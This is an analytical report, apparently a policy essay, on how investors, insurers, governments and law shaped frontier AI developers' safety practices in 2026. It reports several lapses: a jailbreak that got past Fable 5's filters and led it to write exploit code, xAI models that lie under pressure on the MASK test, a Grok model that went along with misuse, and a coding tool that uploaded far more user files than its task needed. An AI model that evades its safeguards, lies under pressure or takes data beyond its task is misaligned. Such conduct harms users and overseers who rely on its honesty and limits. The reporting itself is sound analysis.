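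Shared owners also have few votes at Anthropic. Amazon's and Google's shares generally carry no votes. The founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters, so they can defeat a shareholder proposal even if everyone else supports it. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake, elects most of the directors. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees can jointly overrule the trust. This structure protects Anthropic's safety policy from pressure by impatient shareholders, and also by those who want more safety.

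In China, shared ownership has so far had little visible effect. Zhipu and MiniMax share two large investors, Alibaba and Tencent, but neither company has published the framework it promised. The investors hold only minority stakes, so they may have lacked the power to demand a framework even if they wanted one.

### Would investors accept a costly safety promise?

In July 2024 the policy researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted the opposite. A frontier developer needs billions of dollars for each training run, and only a few investors and computing suppliers can provide that much. They argued that these funders will not tolerate promises that reduce their returns, so even a company founded for the sake of safety must behave like one that maximises profit or lose the money it needs to keep up. Gallagher quotes their conclusion that such policies "can and will easily be discarded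 once they become inconvenient".

Shareholder votes moderately support this prediction. In 2023 and 2024 the investment firm Arjuna Capital asked Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta to report on the dangers of misinformation made with generative AI. The proposal won about 21 percent of the votes at Microsoft and less than 20 percent at Alphabet and Meta. Those totals understate support among outside investors. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls about 60 percent of the votes, so the roughly 17 percent in favor equaled more than two fifths of the votes he did not control. At Apple, which has no controlling shareholder, more than a third of the votes backed a union federation's request for a report on the use of AI. However, all of these proposals failed, and they asked only for reports, which cost far less than delaying a model.

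Investors have set strict conditions on how an AI developer is run when their returns were at stake. In OpenAI's 2024 funding round, they could ask for their money back if the company did not restructure as a for-profit business within two years. The following year SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed to invest up to $30 billion but could cut that by $10 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. No comparable public condition has tied a large investment to passing a safety test.

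Statements by investors and analysts mostly support the same conclusion. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which owns shares in most large listed technology companies, asked boards in 2023 to take responsibility for the risks of AI, as a very diversified investor would if the shared-owner argument were right. But PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), an analysis for investors, scored Anthropic on five dimensions that included governance but not safety, and its governance questions were about who would control the company. 0dev's *Anthropic IPO Prospectus Lists Public Resistance to AI as Key Risk*, a brief aggregator report and so weak evidence, lists competition, profit margins and delayed infrastructure among the topics raised in Anthropic's meetings with investors.

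An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* treated misbehaving models as an investment risk, because an accident could bring lawsuits, tighter regulation and a loss of business customers' trust. The first two depend on the law, so investors who take safety seriously for these reasons would take it less seriously in a country where nobody could sue or regulate the developer.

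Anthropic's funding counts against the strongest version of Hermle and Leicht's argument. According to Mowshowitz, the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. Investors provided that money even though many of them received no vote and Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh the long-term benefit of humanity alongside profit. They may have tolerated this arrangement because it had cost them little. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reported that Anthropic called the returns on its safety spending unclear.

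Computing suppliers may put more pressure on Anthropic than its shareholders do. Some of its contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, and missing one obligation could trigger defaults on others. Shareholders can wait through a bad year, but a developer whose revenue fell during a long pause would still owe those payments.

The commentary *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* observes that each time Anthropic loosened its safety policy, the company was worth more than before. Investors evidently did not punish the changes, but Anthropic's valuation was rising anyway, so the timing doesn't show that investors asked for the changes. When Anthropic's leaders withdrew the promise to pause, they blamed competitors.

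### OpenAI's postponed listing

On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman said that OpenAI would not go public that year because of concerns about AI safety, as Berkowitz and Phifer (2026) reported in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*. The delay hurt investors, since a listing is their easiest way to sell their shares. They did not publicly revolt, which suggests that funders sometimes tolerate a sacrifice for safety.

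Safety may not have been the only reason. *Why OpenAI Paused Its IPO* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) points to OpenAI's mounting losses, infrastructure costs and unstable valuations, any of which could have made autumn 2026 a bad time to sell shares. Waiting also let OpenAI put off publishing risk factors that it could be sued over. Postponing a listing does not by itself delay a model, so the decision is better evidence that investors will wait for their money than that they will accept a slower product.

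### Insurers

Insurers could press developers harder than shareholders do by refusing to cover a company that fails an inspection. Many have instead started by excluding AI from their policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover.

Some newer insurers sell the missing cover after inspecting the product. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, ties insurance for AI agents to an audit against its own standard, which covers security, reliability and harmful outputs. Armilla, which sells cover backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, assesses a model before insuring a business against that model's errors. These audits could spread between countries as security certificates have, because an insurer can use the same checklist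 everywhere.

Insurers are less likely to spread precautions against catastrophe. An insurer that covers at most $50 million loses the same amount whether an accident costs $100 million or $100 billion, so it has little reason to pay for tests aimed at the larger accident. Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

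## Staged release: models that can hack, 2026

Developers have sometimes held back finished models, even though customers, investors and insurers rarely ask them to, since every week of delay costs revenue. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but published only a small version, because it feared people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in steps and the full model that November.

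OpenAI staged GPT-2's release mainly by model size, though it shared the larger versions with selected partners before the public. In 2026 developers staged releases mainly by user, letting vetted security teams use models, or settings of models, that the public could not. A model that finds flaws in software helps the people who repair it as much as the people who break into it, so the developer has to know which group a user belongs to.

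### Mythos Preview and its first users

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by early April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of software flaws that the developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The model found nearly all of the flaws without human guidance and wrote working attacks for many of them.

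Anthropic announced on 7 April that it did not plan to offer the model to the public. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than forty other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source code, the freely shared software that most companies build on. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million of output. Google and Microsoft were launch partners even though both build competing models, probably because their software is so widely used.

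On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic had worked with the US government before the expansion, but no statute specified whom to admit, so a private company largely decided whose infrastructure would get the best available inspection first.

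### Filters instead of a waiting list

Faced with the same danger, OpenAI instead released GPT-5.5 to the public in late April, with filters against hacking requests. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tunes GPT-5.5-Cyber for more permissive security workflows* described the model as OpenAI's answer to Mythos. On 7 May OpenAI added GPT-5.5-Cyber for selected specialists. The Decoder lists three tiers: the public model with standard restrictions, the same model with looser filters for vetted defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, with the fewest restrictions, for people authorised to test a system by attacking it. OpenAI lets vetted customers use it for their internal security but forbids them to pass the access on to their own customers.

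Anthropic moved towards the same design on 9 June, when it released one underlying model as two products. Everyone got Fable 5, which has filters, while the Glasswing partners got Mythos 5 without the filters on hacking. The filters are smaller AI models, called classifiers, that check each exchange. When they detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the older and weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told. Anthropic says this happens in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, and admits that it set the filters strictly enough to block some harmless requests. It also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests, a significant concession because those customers care a great deal about who holds their data.

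Anthropic released the public version nine weeks after judging the first Mythos model too dangerous for general use, a speed that Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) also noted. Only a week before the launch, Anthropic had written that it had not yet built strong enough safeguards and knew of no other developer that had. The company had been improving its filters for months and had doubled the staff working on them, so the filters may have passed its tests in that last week. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic set the standard and decided when it had met it.

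The published tests were encouraging but incomplete. Outside attackers searched for more than 1,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that defeats its filters across a class of harmful tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing.

By October the two companies' arrangements looked much alike. Anthropic now offers security professionals three levels of vetted access, and the Glasswing partners are moving into one of them. Both companies reserve their most permissive versions for vetted users and give the public filtered ones. They no longer treat restricted access as a short stage before general release.

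### The executive order and the export controls

The US government joined this arrangement in June, when President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing. The order directed agencies to build a classified test of how well models can hack, and it let the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom they could choose together with the government. The order thus set out a staged release, first to the government, then to selected companies and finally to the public. It states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or clearance.

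Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to impose a compulsory licence on Anthropic. It sent an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that particular exports need a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to apply export controls to AI models and to access to them. The letter covered Mythos and Fable and applied to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone three days after launch.

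The letter did not give details of the government's concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The trigger appears to have been a report from Amazon, a Glasswing partner and large shareholder in Anthropic. Amazon's researchers had used prompts that got past Fable 5's filters, and the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then ran the same tasks on weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could write the exploit code.

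If those tests are right, the controls denied attackers little that they could not get elsewhere. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and the government may have had a broader worry. Only Fable 5's filters kept the public from using Mythos 5's full hacking ability, so even a small failure might have suggested that a larger one was possible.

The government restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and withdrew the controls on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", meaning the chance that the models would reach the wrong hands. Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July.

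Anthropic changed its practices to redeploy the model. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to help with the testing, computing power for research, and quick notice of serious jailbreaks.

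It also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little skill it takes to use
- how easily others could find it

Amazon's technique would have scored low on the first of these. Such a scale would let developers agree on which discoveries justify pulling a model, and officials could consult it before they act. It would also make developers' responses more alike without a law, although government action prompted the work.

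OpenAI's next release shows state influence more clearly, because the company said it had wanted something else. On 26 June it gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day. The company complied but said in its announcement that such a process should not become the long-term default because it "keeps the best tools from users". Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

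| Model | Date in 2026 | First users | Stated reason for the limit | Wider release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | Eleven launch partners and more than 40 other organisations | It finds and exploits software flaws better than almost any human | None; Fable 5, a filtered model of the same class, on 9 June |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 7 May | Vetted defenders of critical infrastructure | It refuses fewer hacking requests | None; the public has had the filtered GPT-5.5 since late April |
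| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | Glasswing partners | It runs without the filters on hacking | None; Fable 5 is the public version |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | Everyone, until 12 June | Export controls, after a reported jailbreak | 1 July |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June | A small group of partners known to the government | The government asked | After clearance reported on 8 July |

The developers chose the limits in the first three rows, and the government was behind those in the last two.

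### The argument that this is licensing

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argues that the administration now acts as a licensing authority for the most capable models. He says it sets the standard a model must meet through the NSA's classified test, helps choose the trusted partners who get early access, and gave the signal for GPT-5.6's public release. In his account, no single step amounts to licensing, but together they have that effect because every developer has just seen officials shut down Anthropic's product and would find it hard to refuse their requests.

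Lawyers have questioned how much of this would survive a legal challenge. According to an analysis in Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have required permits without a statute, and the courts would have stopped it if it had tried. Another analysis, in Lawfare, finds it far from clear that using a model over the internet counts as an "export". These objections matter less to a developer with a product to sell, because litigation can be slow. Anthropic got Fable 5 back in under three weeks by cooperating, but was still fighting the Pentagon in court in September.

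The comparison with licensing holds for the delay and the power to refuse, but a normal licence also gives its holder some security. Anthropic worked with the US government to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and lost the model three days after it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of a licensing regime, because it is arbitrary and takes effect only after release. Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that another administration might have acted similarly. Anthropic also wants officials to be able to block unsafe releases, if a statute sets out a fair and transparent process. The disagreement is therefore mostly about who writes the rules and whether they are public.

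The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but has not published it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) announced a lawsuit by the advocacy group Protect Democracy to obtain information about it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that it was still unclear on 13 October which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question directly affects safety testing, because the institute that tested Fable 5 belongs to the British government.

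### Why developers held models back

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview exactly eight weeks before the executive order, so the order cannot have caused the restriction. There was some government pressure, since Anthropic was already discussing the model's hacking ability with American officials. But in its announcement, Anthropic presented the restriction as its own plan and mentioned no official request to withhold the model.

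The danger is the best-supported explanation. Anthropic withheld the model because of one ability, hacking, gave it first to the people best placed to repair the damage, and sold a public version once it had filters for that ability. OpenAI, with different investors and a different view of how much to withhold, applied its strictest controls to the same ability.

Fear of lawsuits may have contributed to Anthropic's decision to limit the release, since the victims of an attack might sue the company whose model had made it possible. But Anthropic's announcements about Glasswing do not mention liability, and fear of lawsuits does not explain why the company gave some fifty organisations a model that can hack and subsidised its use. A developer worried mainly about being sued could have lowered its legal risk further by keeping the model internal.

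InfoQ (2026) quoted online commenters who asked whether the warnings about Mythos were marketing and recalled GPT-2, which OpenAI had also held back on safety grounds. A small release could also have suited the company commercially, because Mythos Preview cost two and a half times as much to use as Fable 5 did two months later. Even if publicity about the danger benefited the company, the flaws were real. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 of them in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model.

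Imitation explains less of the similarity between OpenAI's and Anthropic's releases than the dates suggest. GPT-5.5-Cyber appeared a month after Anthropic's Mythos Preview, but OpenAI had started its vetting programme in February, before Anthropic announced the model. OpenAI also did not copy the decision to keep the main model from the public. If anything, Anthropic later adopted OpenAI's combination of filters and vetted tiers. Both companies also draw on OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, which took place while several of Anthropic's founders worked there.

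From 12 June, observers can no longer tell these causes apart. Any American developer that limits a powerful model now knows that the government might otherwise impose limits itself, at a worse time and on worse terms. A cautious launch after that date may reflect the company's own judgment, but the launch is weak evidence of that.

### How long the head start lasts

Restricting a model protects people only until attackers can get a comparable one elsewhere. The most likely source is an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Users can remove such a model's safeguards, and Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, observes that developers lose control once they publish the weights. Filters on Fable 5 don't stop an attacker who runs a different model on a rented computer.

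Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in May that the best open-weight models had lagged closed models by an average of four months in general ability since January 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute put the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a lag of six to seven months in October, based on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

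If the lag behind Mythos Preview was four to seven months, an open model with equal hacking skill would have appeared between early August and early November 2026. Epoch's October figure of six to seven months is too coarse to confirm that one had, because counting back from its publication date gives a range from mid-March to mid-April, which includes the Mythos announcement. The typical lag may also be too short for a model so far ahead of its competitors. On 2 June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have such models within six to twelve months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

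The federal scheme does not lengthen the head start. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the scheme leaves out open models, and quotes the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer as saying that it was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. The scheme is voluntary, so it can slow only the American companies that take part. Their restrictions stop working once any other developer publishes a capable model.

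The value of a few months depends on how fast defenders can use them. Finding flaws now takes less time than checking and fixing them. In May, an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) described the progress made on flaws that Mythos Preview had found in more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model had rated 6,202 of them as serious. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these, found that 1,587 were real and agreed that 1,094 were serious. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75.

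That was one flaw in seven, six weeks into the project. The count was early, because maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and it probably missed some repairs that nobody announced. But serious flaws took an average of two weeks to fix, often in projects that depend on volunteers, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

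## Mistral and xAI: failing grades under strict and light law

Anthropic and OpenAI restricted their best hacking models in 2026, but several competitors have adopted few safety practices. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, compared nine developers in its AI Safety Index of July 2026. Seven outside reviewers graded the companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, using evidence the institute had collected on 37 indicators up to 3 June. The institute then averaged the grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A.

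| Company | Home | Overall score | Safety framework | Current harms | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | B- | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | United Kingdom, American-owned | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | C- | D- | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | D- | C- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D- | C- | No |
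| xAI | United States | 0.65 | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | No |

xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed overall, so each of the three regions has a failing company.

### What nine companies can show

The five American-owned companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, a gap of 1.04. The range among the American-owned companies, from Anthropic down to xAI, is 2.01, almost twice the gap. This comparison slightly understates national differences, because a range depends only on the two most extreme companies. The gap is also unlikely to be pure chance, since only three of the 56 ways to pick three of these eight companies give an average as low as the Chinese one. A developer's home country is therefore associated with its score, but knowing that a company is American is little help in predicting whether it scores more like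 Anthropic or xAI.

Nothing similar is possible for Europe, because Mistral is the only European-owned company in the index. The institute chose companies partly so that North America, Europe and Asia would each have at least one. Mistral's score still shows that a strict home law does not guarantee good grades, and Anthropic's shows that good grades are possible under a light one. But Mistral's score can't show that the AI Act has failed, because the evidence stops two months before the EU could fine anyone under the Act's rules for general-purpose models, and nobody knows how Mistral would have scored without the Act.

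The publisher's views are a reason for caution. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns. One indicator gives companies credit for endorsing a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that calls for prohibiting superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus that it is safe. Reviewers with these views may well grade too harshly, but harshness towards every company would lower all nine scores and would not by itself put Mistral below Meta.

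The index also depends on what companies disclose, which is a more serious problem for the ranking. The five companies that answered the survey have the five highest scores. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, or answering may itself have earned points.

The dependence on disclosure matters especially for Mistral. A developer that signs the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice must give its full framework to the AI Office, but it has to publish only a summary, and only if publication is needed to assess or reduce a severe risk. Mistral could therefore have a detailed framework that the reviewers never saw.

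### Mistral: signatures without a public framework

Mistral has made the same promises as companies that scored far higher. It signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 and the whole EU Code in 2025, whereas xAI signed only the Code's safety chapter. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the Code requires a signatory to state in its framework who oversees severe risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that it is done properly. The signatory must also give those people enough money, staff, information and computing power. Mistral has published no framework, so outsiders can't see whom it has chosen for these roles.

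The Act's strictest duties apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and a rough calculation suggests that Mistral's newest model, Mistral Large 4, is one of them. Mistral trained it on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, each of which can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second. Developers typically get around 35 percent of a chip's peak speed during training. At that rate, the chips would pass the EU's threshold in about five weeks but would need almost a year to reach California's, which is ten times as high. Mistral therefore probably has to test the model for severe risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the weights under European law, while SB 53 probably doesn't cover the model at all. The Act excuses developers of open models from some paperwork, but not if the model counts as posing systemic risk.

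Mistral's leaders doubt that the most serious of these risks are real. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told The New York Times in 2024 that he did not believe in artificial general intelligence and compared discussion of it to talk of creating God. The index's reviewers judged Mistral the most dismissive of frontier model risks among the nine companies.

In response to the index, the company told Axios that its customers decide how to adapt and deploy its open-weight models and can build in the safety controls they need. It sees a greater risk in a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everybody, and regards open models that anyone can examine as the check on that power.

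This reply is partly fair. One of the index's indicators is whether a developer stops users from removing a model's safeguards by retraining it, which no company can do once it has published the weights. But Z.ai and DeepSeek also publish weights, and both scored higher than Mistral. A developer that publishes weights can still publish a safety framework, as Nvidia has done. The controls that a bank adds to its own copy of a model also don't restrict a copy that a criminal downloads.

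### Are Mistral's models dangerous enough to need more?

Large 4's hacking ability makes it much harder to defend Mistral by arguing that a company with weaker models has less to test for. That defence was reasonable for years. The model now ranks among the top five on an independent index of cybersecurity ability, and it solves 93 percent of Cybench, a set of 40 problems from security competitions. Mistral reports a score of 82 percent, the highest of any model, on a test of reproducing a real software flaw and then repairing it.

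Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score near zero on that last test because they refuse to do it. Mistral advertises the difference, arguing that defenders often have to prove a flaw is real before anyone will fix it, and that a company under attack needs a model that won't refuse. Anthropic and OpenAI offer vetted customers versions with looser filters for the same reasons, but Mistral gives the ability to everyone.

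How much danger this adds depends on what attackers already had. Mistral describes Large 4 as competitive with the strongest open models overall, and most of those are Chinese. An attacker who could already download one of them gains less from Large 4 than its scores suggest. But every developer except the first to release such a model could make the same argument, and it is weak for a model with the top score on a hacking test.

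Mistral did take one precaution that its American competitors also take, a staged release. On 6 October it opened a moderated version of Large 4 to the public through its own servers. It gave cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities a less moderated version with greater hacking ability, so that they could attack it before the weights came out. Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) reported the release of the weights on 29 October, so outsiders had 23 days to find a reason to stop it. Mistral ended by releasing a model that it can't recall, whereas Anthropic kept the unfiltered Mythos models for vetted users.

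### xAI and its rule about lying

A leader's statements about the danger of AI are evidently a poor guide to what the company does. Mensch and Elon Musk, xAI's founder, disagree completely about the danger, yet both of their companies failed. Musk has called AI an existential threat and more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, recalled those statements when xAI launched the model without a system card. Doubts about catastrophic risk therefore don't seem to explain Mistral's record.

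xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher. The fuller version, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), followed on 20 August. It contained something most of its competitors had avoided, which was a number that could stop a release. xAI would deploy a model only if its "dishonesty rate" was below one in two on a test called MASK.

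MASK measures whether a model says what it believes when it has a reason not to. Testers ask the model a question in a scenario that pressures it to lie, such as one where it plays a company's spokesperson. They also ask about the same fact in neutral settings to establish what the model believes. If its neutral answers are consistent and its answer under pressure contradicts them, the model has lied. A model that gives the same wrong answer in both settings is mistaken but counts as honest.

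On 28 August, eight days after publishing the rule, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model that had lied on 71.9 percent of the questions. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI releases agentic coding model* (2025) gives the release date.

xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) disclosed the result and defended the release. The company intended the model for coding and did not expect many people to use it as a general assistant, so it saw no serious concern. It also suggested that its safety training might be partly responsible, because that training taught the model to answer every request without clear criminal intent, including requests to say something false.

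This is partly reasonable, because MASK was designed for conversation and xAI ran it without the software tools through which programmers normally use the model. However, the rule covered "system deployment" and made no exception for coding models. According to the same card, xAI ran the tests because people can use the model for general chat. Gallagher adds that dishonesty may matter more in a coding agent, which acts on a computer with less supervision than a chatbot gets.

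| Model | Release | Dishonesty on MASK | Under xAI's limit of 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 43% | Yes |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | No |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 47% with reasoning, 63% without | Only with reasoning |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | November 2025 | 49% | Yes, by one point |
| Grok 4.20 | Early 2026 | 27%, on a modified test | Yes |

The figures for Grok 4 Fast come from *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a page in Microsoft's catalogue of models for business customers. By these figures, the coding model was not the only one to exceed the limit, since customers could also use Grok 4 Fast with its reasoning off.

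Critics disliked the rule before they knew that xAI had broken it. The LessWrong forum post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. A limit of one lie in two is also very generous. If the critics are right, the breach itself may have done little harm. It still matters because xAI chose the test, set the limit, found that the model exceeded it, and released the model anyway. The index's reviewers concluded that xAI has no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a release decision.

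### What xAI has done since

xAI's public testing has improved. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes outside evaluators who tested an early version for catastrophic misuse and for scheming. It also reports results that embarrass the company. When a customer's instructions encouraged misuse, for instance, the model went along in 32 percent of audit scenarios, compared with 16 percent for Grok 4. The card ran to eight pages. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, published after xAI became part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, runs to about forty and includes sections on child safety and mental health. SpaceX also says that Grok 4.7, released in September, set records on two tests of whether models block malicious biology and hacking requests, according to Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*.

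xAI's worst failures have been in its products. The index's reviewers gave it an F for current harms, citing reports that people had used Grok to produce sexual images of children on a mass scale and to undress people in photographs. On 1 December 2026, MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) reported that New Mexico had sued Musk, xAI, X and SpaceX over sexual images of real children in the state. The state alleges that the companies ignored warnings from their own staff.

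Devin Kim, an engineer who left xAI in September 2025, makes a similar complaint. He claims in a California lawsuit that the company fired him for raising safety concerns (Mullick, 2026, *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns*). Kim was particularly worried that Grok might encourage discrimination and spread information about weapons of mass destruction, according to *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (凤凰网科技, 2026). No court has ruled on either set of allegations. The reviewers, working from public evidence, found no sign of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

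### Companies that can do without approval

Staff, customers and reputation restrain a developer only to the extent that it needs them. Mensch worked at DeepMind before founding Mistral, and xAI's founding team included researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI and Google, so both companies began with people who knew how other developers test their models. But a new employer won't keep up those testing practices unless it gives someone the authority to insist on them. If Kim's account is true, xAI denied staff that authority.

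Customers have put little pressure on either company to adopt stronger safeguards. Mistral lists the insurer AXA, the bank HSBC and the carmaker BMW among its clients, and sells them "sovereign AI", meaning models that they control themselves. A buyer who wants independence from American suppliers is unlikely to ask for more refusals. Microsoft had more reason to object to xAI's coding model, but it still offers the model to customers. *Grok Code Fast 1*, another Microsoft catalogue page, says that the company's own evaluations found the model less safe than others it had tested and sells directly.

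xAI reacted quickly when the problem was customers' data. In July 2026 a test showed that its programming tool, Grok Build, had uploaded 5.1 gigabytes of a user's files for a task that needed 192 kilobytes, about 26,000 times too much. Musk promised to delete everything that users had uploaded until then, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). Customers who feared for their own files got a concession within days, while a model that lied in most MASK scenarios stayed on sale.

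Legal deadlines appear to have changed xAI's documents more reliably than criticism did. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) is dated 30 December, two days before SB 53 took effect, and states that it complies with that law. The August version focused on events that kill more than a hundred people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The December version adopted California's definition of a catastrophe, which sets the threshold at more than fifty deaths or serious injuries.

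The next version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), took effect on 30 June, about a month before the EU could impose fines. It adds harmful manipulation to the main risks and attributes the term to the EU's Code. No American state law requires this addition, so the most likely reason is the EU's rules for selling in its market. xAI's testing for manipulation was thin, at least in April, when it tested Grok 4.20 with a game in which the model tries to trick another model into saying a code word. xAI admitted that the game was particularly simple.

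In the June framework, xAI also promises a full risk assessment every year and adds state-sponsored hackers to the attackers its security should address. In other respects, xAI commits to less. The December version had kept the limit of one lie in two and the limit of one answer in twenty on restricted biology and chemistry questions. The June version's passages on weapons, loss of control and acceptable risk contain no numerical limit, so a model that lied 71.9 percent of the time would no longer break a rule stated there.

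## Chinese developers: binding law, different practices

xAI rewrote its safety framework as legal deadlines approached. Chinese developers have worked under binding rules for generative AI since August 2023, longer than developers in California or Europe, so they are a good test of what home law does. They register their models with the government before launch, which SB 53 does not require. Yet by mid-2026 three of the strongest, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had published no safety framework.

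### From registration to incident report

A developer's duties begin when it offers a model to the public in mainland China. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, exempted research and services for foreign users from its generative AI measures. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that a developer must pass a security assessment and register the model before release if its service could sway public opinion. In practice, that condition excludes few products. Qian examined more than 6,000 filings made by November 2025 and writes in *China's AI Landscape* that developers must file every public-facing model before launch.

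To pass the assessment, a developer has to show that its model upholds "core socialist values", does not discriminate, respects individual rights and is adequately reliable. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025, sets numerical criteria for these aims. The standard is formally a recommendation, but it is meant to support registration and testing, so a developer that ignored it would put its application at risk. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax, which must pass the assessment themselves, helped draft the standard.

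The developer first samples each source of training data, before and after collecting from it, and drops the source if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It then builds a list of keywords and three sets of test questions. An appendix gives minimum sizes for these.

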